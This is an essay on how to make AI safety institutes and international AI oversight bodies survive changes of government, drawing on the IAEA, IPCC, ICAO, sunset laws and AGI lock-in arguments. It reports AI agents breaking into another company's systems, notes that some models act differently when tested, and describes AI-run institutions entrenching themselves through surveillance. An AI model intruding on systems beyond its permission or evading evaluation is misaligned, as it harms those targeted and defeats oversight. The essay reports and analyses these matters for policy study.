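The British government has promised legislation but has not introduced a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said that legislation would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. His proposal would cover access and some independence, but it left open who would appoint the head, how the institute would be funded and whether it would have to publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister for AI in September 2026 whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced a private member's bill for a new AI Authority, but such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

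Ministers could copy much of a good statute from existing British bodies.

| Design point | Kyle's 2024 promise | British precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from abolition | Arm's-length status | Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by order in the first ten years after its founding act |
| Appointment and dismissal of the head | Not settled | A Commons committee can veto both at the Office for Budget Responsibility |
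| Publication | Not settled | The budget office must publish its forecasts |
| Access to information | Binding agreements with companies | The budget office has a legal right to the government information it needs |

The budget office has had its own statute since 2011. It survived the change of government in 2024, and the new government soon gave it more powers. In September 2022, under Liz Truss, the Treasury announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Investors sold British government bonds, and some of them cited the missing forecast. The bond market's reaction helped the office, but an AI institute has no such support. A determined majority in Parliament could repeal any of these protections, so a British statute would mostly delay changes and force an open debate.

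### The main trade-offs

**Secrecy or publication.** Companies generally want confidentiality. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice, who feared that audits and data sharing would expose trade secrets. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups instead asked the Senate for mandatory audits that are both independent and transparent. The testers have more bargaining power than they may think. Reich argued that companies gain from outside tests because they can say they are not assessing themselves. A government that backs that claim can reasonably insist on publishing the results, including what it did not test, so that readers don't mistake a few narrow tests for a certificate of safety. The body can usually report that a model gives dangerous help without publishing the instructions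 that produced it.

**Closeness to ministers or independence.** Wallsten favours independence, and would even put his institute far from any political capital. But his institute would study companies' incentives and would not need their models, so distance would do it little harm. A testing body needs classified information about weapons and a quick way to warn the government. The AI Security and Innovation Act gives the centre's director a place in White House policy discussions and a direct line to the National Security Council. This closeness is useful if the director can also publish. Without a duty to publish, a body close to ministers can easily become a private adviser whose unwelcome warnings never reach the public.

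**A narrow mandate is probably better** for a body whose founders care more about its purpose than its survival, as long as the mandate covers any serious harm from advanced AI and not only the dangers that worried people in the year it passed. The evidence from older bodies is mixed. General-purpose international organizations were unusually durable, but some Republicans resented the Office of Technology Assessment for spreading into health care. Reich thought the American institute's focus on national security helped it, because a new administration would also worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would broaden the British institute's role to include building up the country's testing industry, partly so that the institute depends less on early access to models. But an oversight body that also promoted an industry would sooner or later have to publish a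 finding that hurt the companies it was promoting.

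## Designing international AI bodies that outlast changes of government

The international AI bodies founded since 2023 are less vulnerable to any one election than a national body is, but none is based on a treaty, and several depend heavily on one host.

### The bodies that exist

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' evolving priorities. The network published its first guidance in July 2026. The guidance covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and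 making different testers' results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

This technical work is useful, but members also bring national aims to it. NIST (2026) said that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research every year. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)).

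The third effort, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel's work. China nominated an adviser. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

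| Body | Legal basis | Staff and money | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Agreement among its members, no treaty | No permanent secretariat or budget of its own | Britain as coordinator, and each member's own government |
| UN panel | General Assembly resolution | Staff from UN bodies; no membership dues of its own | The UN's budget and the secretary-general |
| Global Dialogue | The same resolution | The UN organizes it | Governments' willingness to attend |
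| *International AI Safety Report* | Mandate from the 2023 summit, no treaty | 14 secretariat staff, nine in the British institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec | Britain, which commissioned it |

Only the UN bodies have the support of a permanent secretariat, and the panel still borrows its staff. Citizen Portal reports that the staff come from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The safety report depends the most on a single government. A British prime minister who lost interest could take away most of its secretariat without consulting the other countries.

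Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and also co-chairs the UN panel, so a dispute that damaged his standing would hurt both.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

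### Inspection, as at the IAEA

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The body would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The comparison is still popular. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for regulating AI similarly to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

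The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal that governments hand over nuclear material to an agency that would share it out for peaceful uses. That pool never amounted to much. The agency opened in 1957 with two jobs, promoting nuclear energy and checking that states did not divert it to weapons. States deliberately and openly made inspection central to its work after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept it.

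The agency has kept to inspection since then, with some serious failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Until then they had mostly checked the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency approved a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. In 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's plutonium figures, but inspection provided no means of acting on that warning. The government left the agency in 1994, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

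The biggest problem with the IAEA analogy is that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civilian sites they choose to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rule would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspection, even though they have nearly all the leading developers.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI because nuclear inspectors can measure a few well-defined materials, while AI is mostly software. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

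Supporters reply that inspectors could count chips. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centres occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would then give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and they would check it against the fingerprints. This could show, without revealing the model to a rival, that a developer had broken an agreed limit on training. The method would be less useful if developers learned to build dangerous models with few chips.

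Inspectors would also need to know what a finished model can do. Uranium gives the same reading whoever measures it, but some models behave differently when they are being tested. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

### Scientific assessment, as at the IPCC

Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and several colleagues proposed an international panel on AI safety in October 2023. It would assess the state of AI and its risks without recommending policy, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has completed six rounds of reports. Governments approve the outline, scientists write the report, and governments then review the summary line by line.

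That last step makes it hard for a government to disown the result later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by countries' income level from a summary on reducing emissions, although they stayed in the full report. The IPCC has mostly stuck to its purpose, but each round takes six or seven years, and politics has made approval harder.

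The UN's AI panel departs from this model by keeping governments out of its reports. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute behind that choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

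This makes the panel much faster than the IPCC. On 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a brief on the incident. An IPCC report begun that July might have appeared in 2032. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the panel's finding that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

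Thematic briefs like this one are faster to produce than the annual reports but get less scientific review. The founding resolution also did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, an assembly of all member governments sets these rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed.

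Ties like these don't prove that anyone influenced a finding, but they give a hostile government an easy reason to dismiss it. The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, after a mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers led to an outside review. The AI panel would do better to publish strict conflict-of-interest rules before it makes a comparable mistake.

Hadrien Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that one assessment could not serve every purpose. They wanted a broad UN report and a separate, independent one on the risks of advanced AI. Roughly this arrangement now exists, though the same person heads both.

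### Technical standards, as at ICAO

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences and air traffic control. It grew out of a 1944 treaty and has 193 members. Two-thirds of its 36-member council must vote for a new standard, which then takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot comply must tell the others how its rules differ. ICAO also audits governments' safety oversight, and countries can restrict flights by airlines from those that fall short.

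Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues adapted this arrangement for AI in 2023. Their proposed organization would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse to export specialized chips to uncertified countries or import products that relied on those countries' AI. Inspectors would need much less access to companies' secrets than under the IAEA model.

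ICAO has kept its safety purpose for eight decades, but it has moved slowly on standards that would cost the industry money. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries were supposed to limit aviation emissions through ICAO, but its members did not agree on a worldwide offsetting scheme until 2016.

Governments can also enforce aviation rules by refusing entry to foreign airlines, as France can with flights to Paris. They may have no equivalent for AI, since anyone can download an open model. Trade restrictions would do little against the United States, because most countries need its chips and models more than it needs their approval. In 2024, Huw Roberts and colleagues doubted that states would agree on any strong new AI organization while competing so hard, and preferred to improve existing bodies and the coordination between them.

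### Technical work and security work

An AI inspectorate would be both a technical body and a security body, and technical bodies tend to last longer than security bodies. If we assume that economic organizations have a half-life of 65 years, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates of relative risk imply that a technical body would have about a 78% chance of lasting 50 years, and a security body about 38%.

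The IAEA has combined inspection with technical help for nearly seventy years, probably in part because its help with cancer treatment, crop research and reactor safety benefits countries that have no interest in weapons inspection. An AI body could offer access to computing power in the same way. At the November 2026 summit in Barbados, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic supply. A body that both hands out chips and inspects their use would have a conflict of interest, so separate departments with separate budgets should do the two jobs.

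A safer design would assign standards and inspection to separate organizations. If a crisis between the great powers ended inspections, the standards body could keep its staff and continue its work.

An international body that only inspects can quickly lose its members' trust, as the UN found in Iraq. The Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on experts lent by governments and on intelligence those governments shared. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. That December, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

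### Money, votes and exits

| | IAEA | IPCC | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | Decisions of two UN bodies | Treaty |
| Core funding | Compulsory dues | Voluntary contributions | Compulsory dues |
| Main decisions | Usually a majority of a 35-member board | Consensus of governments | Two-thirds of the council for new standards |
| Leaving | Written notice, with no waiting period | No treaty to leave | One year's notice |

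Compulsory dues, which UN bodies call assessed contributions, are better than donations for an organization that may have to offend its donors. The IPCC, which relies on donations, appealed to its members for more money in July 2025, cut staff travel and left a post vacant, even before the United States, historically its largest funder, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving.

A member can still refuse to pay compulsory dues. The United States reportedly left the World Health Organization (WHO) while still owing its dues for 2024 and 2025. An AI body should therefore hold a reserve and cap each member's share of the budget. No country pays more than 22% of the UN's regular budget. If a member with that share left, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover its dues for about four and a half years.

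A notice period lets the next government cancel a withdrawal if it takes office before the period ends. In July 2020 President Trump gave the WHO a year's notice, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal the following January. Trump's second notice, given in January 2025, expired while he was still in office. A one-year notice period extends past the next presidential inauguration only if the president gives notice in the last year of a four-year term. A two-year period would do so if notice came in the last two years. A four-year period would always reach the next inauguration, but few governments would join on those terms, and a member that wanted to stop cooperating could do so without formally leaving.

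The voting rule should depend on the kind of decision. Unanimity suits the founding treaty, because a country that never consented will not let inspectors in. Technical standards should not require unanimity, since one government could block updates to the tests while the models changed. ICAO's rule, under which a standard takes effect unless most members object, fits AI much better. Governments should not vote on test results at all. They could negotiate a joint summary of a scientific report, as they do at the IPCC, provided the scientists had already published the full text.

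### Staff, records and a successor

An international AI body needs its own testers. If it relies on staff lent by the American and British institutes, a change of policy in Washington or London could leave it without testers. Other members may also suspect the borrowed staff of working for their home governments, as happened with UNSCOM. Treaty organizations with more than 50 staff have also tended to last longer, and the safety report's secretariat has 14.

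The people who lead an international AI body should not all leave at once. According to Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, all 40 panel members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Their terms end three weeks after the next American presidential inauguration, and a secretary-general who did not choose the first panel will recommend their replacements. Replacing a third of the members each year would keep some experience on the panel and make it harder to change its direction all at once.

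Several countries should hold copies of the test methods and results, for the same reason that the Jesuits needed houses beyond the reach of the rulers who expelled them. Most testing software can be public. Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The body could encrypt this material and split the key among five countries, so that any three could unlock it together but no two could. If, for illustration, each country independently had a 20% chance of becoming unwilling to help over twenty years, the chance of recovering the material would be 80% with a single host and 94% with the five-way split.

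Copies are of little use without people who know how to apply them. Britain's institute has agreements with its counterparts in Australia and Canada that could lead to staff exchanges, and the Canadian agreement also covers coordinated evaluations. Repeating one another's tests would be the best way for institutes to find out whether one could take over another's work.

An AI body's founding treaty should also name a default successor, which could inherit its records, money and staff contracts. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, it gave the new commission all of UNSCOM's assets and archives, so the inspectors did not have to start again. The treaty could also start the transfer automatically if the governing body failed to meet for two years, which would stop a dormant organization from keeping work that another could do.

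### China and the size of the group

No existing AI body has the firm support of both leading AI powers. The institutes' network includes the United States but not China. The safety report has a Chinese adviser but no American backing. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

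The United States objects to more than this one panel. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", said Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. She warned against giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Trump administration prefers to work with like-minded countries. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

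A small group of allies can share secrets and agree quickly. But it also depends more on each member, and an AI oversight body of this kind would depend mostly on the United States. American companies could always argue for loosening rules that did not bind China.

Nuclear power and aviation suggest that the right size for an international body depends on its job. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, because checks on weapons programmes meant little without both superpowers' support. It did not join ICAO until 1970, but the other members built a working system of standards without it. A standards body for AI could likewise begin with the present network and admit China once both sides saw a use for it. An inspectorate would have little reason to exist if either China or the United States were missing at the start.

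After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A bilateral channel has no secretariat, and either side can stop answering. But it is cheap to run and useful to both, and a similar channel, the Washington–Moscow hotline set up in 1963, outlasted the Soviet Union. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that the two countries could agree on more if they had ways to check each other's commitments.

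Other governments can prepare in the meantime. Britain plans to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries could not inspect the leading developers on their own, because five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. But if the United States and China ever agreed to inspections, they would need trained testers who work for neither of them.

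## The case against permanent oversight bodies

Protecting an oversight body from future governments takes time and political effort that its founders could spend on testing AI systems. The same measures would protect the body just as well if it had the wrong job or a bad government had taken it over.

### If the next ten years matter most

Forecasters disagree about whether the next ten years will be decisive for AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. The records of abbeys and guilds may seem useless to someone who expects the decade to be decisive.

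On Patel's forecast, an American oversight body first has to get through one presidential inauguration, in January 2029. On Erdil's, it has to get through three. If we again assume that each change of party carries a 25% risk to the mission, and that every inauguration brings such a change, the body has a 75% chance of keeping its mission through one inauguration and a 42% chance through three. If better design cuts the risk to 10%, those chances rise to 90% and 73%. Durability is therefore worth having even on the faster forecast, though the gain is about half as large (15 percentage points rather than 31).

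The long record is also evidence about short crises. Governments closed most of the abbeys and many of the universities in a few brief waves, so survival over centuries largely depended on getting through one bad decade. A decade with very advanced AI could be unusually eventful too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do any human job would speed up the research and politics behind wars and shifts of power, so a single year might bring a great deal of turmoil. The objection is still right that timing matters, since a protection that takes ten years to build would arrive well after Patel's date.

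### Outdated missions and sunset clauses

A permanent body can keep doing a job that its founders misjudged or that nobody needs any more. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI, made a version of this argument in a press release on Capitol Releases about the FRONTIER Act. He said AI moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them in place will not work.

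The United Nations has had trouble ending old mandates for decades. Its *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) states that more than 85% of active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination. Over 30% of the subjects of General Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still the subject of resolutions in 2024. Some of this is reasonable, because many of the problems persist. But more than half of the resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 have repeated over 80% of the previous text. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) reports that over 15% of the Assembly's new mandates in 2024 came without new money. Those mandates have to compete for existing funds with old ones that nobody has ended.

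A review that began in 2006 tried to examine UN mandates one by one and made almost no progress. The 2025 report recommended putting expiry clauses in new resolutions instead. In March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 to reform how it writes mandates (Hossain, 2026, *UN80*). But the text promises review clauses for new mandates and "retirement clauses" only "as appropriate" (reproduced in Dodds, 2026, *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*).

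Sunset clauses, which end a body or law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, are a firmer version of the same idea. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) describes their two usual parts as a deadline that forces a decision and a framework for reviewing past performance. Gersen noted in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that most laws Congress passes are limited in duration in some way.

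Texas has one of the best-documented systems, in which a renewal typically lasts 12 years. Before an agency expires, the staff of a special commission spend three to eight months reviewing it, starting with whether the state still needs it. The commission then holds a public hearing and votes on what to recommend. An agency that isn't renewed has a year to wind down.

Most Texas agencies survive sunset review. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. These led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it merged or moved elsewhere, for a total of about 16% of reviews. If every agency faced that risk once every 12 years, and no other, the half-life would be about 48 years, far longer than the 18 years for the federal agencies in Lewis's study. In 2025 the Texas Lottery Commission ended because no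 renewal bill passed, but the lottery went to another agency.

Sunset reviews seem to do more to revise agencies than to end them. Since 2001, about 80% of the Texas commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. Its 2018–19 review of alcohol regulation found rules that had barely changed since 1935, and the state then cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. But the sunset system had already existed for about forty years by then, so the example also shows the limits of scheduled review. The commission is reporting on its own work, so its account is probably favourable.

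Results elsewhere suggest that sunset laws have much of their effect early. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that 36 states adopted such laws from 1976 onward. Those states had ended 271 bodies by 1982 but only about 325 in total by January 1989. Florida ended 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones. Twelve states repealed or suspended their laws, and most of those had part-time legislators with too few staff for serious reviews.

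A recent study of the states reached a similar conclusion about timing. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes research with T. Jones, concludes that sunset clauses work when legislators might let an agency lapse, and otherwise become "symbolic deadlines". *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, describes the benefit as a one-time clearing out and reports that sunset laws for agencies raised economic output per person by 27 to 60% over time. An effect that large is very hard to believe for laws that mostly end minor boards, and output per person doesn't measure whether the surviving agencies kept to their purpose.

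Congress often ignores its own expiry dates. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 funding authorizations that had expired before the 2026 budget year, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of spending that year. Those dates apply to Congress's guidance on funding, while the laws that create the programmes usually stay in force. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a stricter expiry date because it covered the agency's whole mandate. The EU founded ENISA in 2004, extended its mandate in 2008, 2011 and 2013, and made it permanent in 2019. For a useful technical body, expiry dates may bring only repeated renewals and some uncertainty for the staff.

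The danger is greater for a body with powerful enemies, because an expiry date means its supporters must pass a law to keep it, when otherwise its opponents would have to pass one to end it. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 30% chance of opposing an oversight body. All three must normally agree to repeal a permanent statute, and the chance that all three oppose the body is about 3%. Any one of them can block a renewal, and the chance that at least one opposes the body is about 66%. In practice, a party's members in the House, the Senate and the White House tend to hold the same view, which narrows the gap. A company that wanted the body gone would still find it much easier to delay a renewal bill than to get a repeal passed.

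Some American AI bills use expiry dates more carefully. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI. According to LegisTrack, the programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, and would have to produce a plan for permanent oversight. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the federal rules worked badly, the states would get their powers back without having to persuade Congress.

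### When a worse government inherits the body

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that procedures governments adopt for accountability can later serve a government with worse aims, and can be hard to undo. The best-known historical example is the careful population registers that Dutch municipalities kept before the Second World War, which included each person's religion. The German occupiers used them to find Jews. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the records survived.

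An AI oversight body could hold things that a bad government would also want. It might have copies of the most capable models, some without their usual safeguards, and test results showing which are best at hacking. If the body could block releases, a president could use that power to punish companies that refused a favour. The longer the body lasts, the more governments inherit it. If each new government had a 10% chance of wanting to misuse it, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would.

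A bad government might build such powers anyway, but it would need time, votes and willing staff, and its opponents could see what it was doing. Fixed terms and other forms of insulation are meant to keep such a government from taking over an existing body, and they may well slow the takeover. But fixed terms also keep that government's appointees in office after voters have removed it.

The size of the problem depends mostly on the body's powers. A body that only tests models and publishes the results gives a bad government little it can misuse, although the government may want to suppress the findings. Powers to seize models or stop releases are much more dangerous under such a government, and so are better candidates for an expiry date.

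Britain has long required Parliament to renew its consent to the army. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade a standing army in peacetime without that consent, and Parliament still has to pass a new act at least every five years to keep the law on military discipline in force. Renewal is now routine, but no government can keep an army for long without Parliament's agreement. The army has lasted for more than three centuries under this arrangement.

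### Institutions that AI could make permanent

The half-lives of older organizations are based on bodies whose members quarrelled, retired and died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these limits. They define AGI as AI that matches any particular human at every task and costs no more. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years.

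The argument starts with how an institution could preserve its goal. Written rules always leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An institution with AGI could also store a mind and ask it about new cases. That mind might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

The institution would then staff itself with copies of AI systems that share the goal. These copies would never need successors and would have no private ambitions, so the agency problem would largely disappear. An AI that learns on the job might still change its values. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its working systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original,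 give them the evidence in different orders, and follow the majority.

Error correction protects the stored minds from damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in many places prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

Other people could still attack the institution, so the last step assumes that it has uncontested economic and military dominance. It could gain that dominance if most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. Loyal AI systems could far outnumber people, which would make surveillance affordable. The institution would use that surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival power or weapons capable of worldwide destruction.

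All of this concerns feasibility, and *AGI and Lock-in* says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The argument also depends on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, which nobody has done yet. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would need to align only AI of roughly human ability, and could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors.

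They are less certain that an institution could prevent drift than that it could store information or hold on to power. A majority vote among copies of one system removes random errors, but the copies share its flaws, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. The institution could refuse to consider such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. That would make it stable but very bad at noticing its own mistakes. Institutions that kept thinking about ethics might arrive at similar values wherever they started, in which case only closed-minded ones could preserve an arbitrary goal.

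Finnveden and colleagues also worry that a single cyberattack could do worldwide damage if one institution held so much power. The evidence that mortality causes instability is mixed. An analysis by Anders Sandberg that they mention found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Despite these doubts, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilization.

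No AI safety institute is anywhere near that kind of dominance, so the argument is a poor reason to keep one weak. But it does undermine the old assurance that bad institutions eventually die. A limited version could arrive quite soon. An oversight body might use AI systems for most of its testing, and train one on its founding debates to judge whether later changes fit its mission. The body would never lose that adviser to retirement or a job in industry, but one of the companies it oversees would probably have supplied it.

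### What should be hard to change and what should expire

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes. For an oversight body, that means protecting its duty to find and report the facts while leaving voters free to change what the government does about them. Giving one of the body's powers an expiry date makes sense if misusing that power would do more harm than losing it.

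| Part of the design | How it should change or end | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test advanced AI and publish the results | No expiry date; only a new law can remove it | Opponents could end a temporary duty by delaying its renewal |
| Test methods and the definition of models covered | Review every two years; the old version stays in force until a new one replaces it | The technology changes faster than the law |
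| Power to block a release | Expires after five to seven years unless the legislature renews it | A later government could misuse it |
| Copies of models and company secrets | The body deletes them after the test and any appeal | A later government could take them |
| Authority of AI systems to make decisions | Expires every year, and people can overrule any decision | Errors could last as long as the systems do |
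| The legislature's power to change or abolish the body | No limits | Voters need a way to correct the founders' mistakes |

The power to block a release is the hardest to let expire, because a dangerous model might appear a month after the power lapsed. Legislators could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote on renewal well before the deadline, so that opponents would have to vote the power down openly.

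Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 could accept the same division but would change the order of work. Money, testers and access to models would come first, then a short statute with a duty to publish. Endowments and long staggered terms could wait, since they would do little good before 2030.
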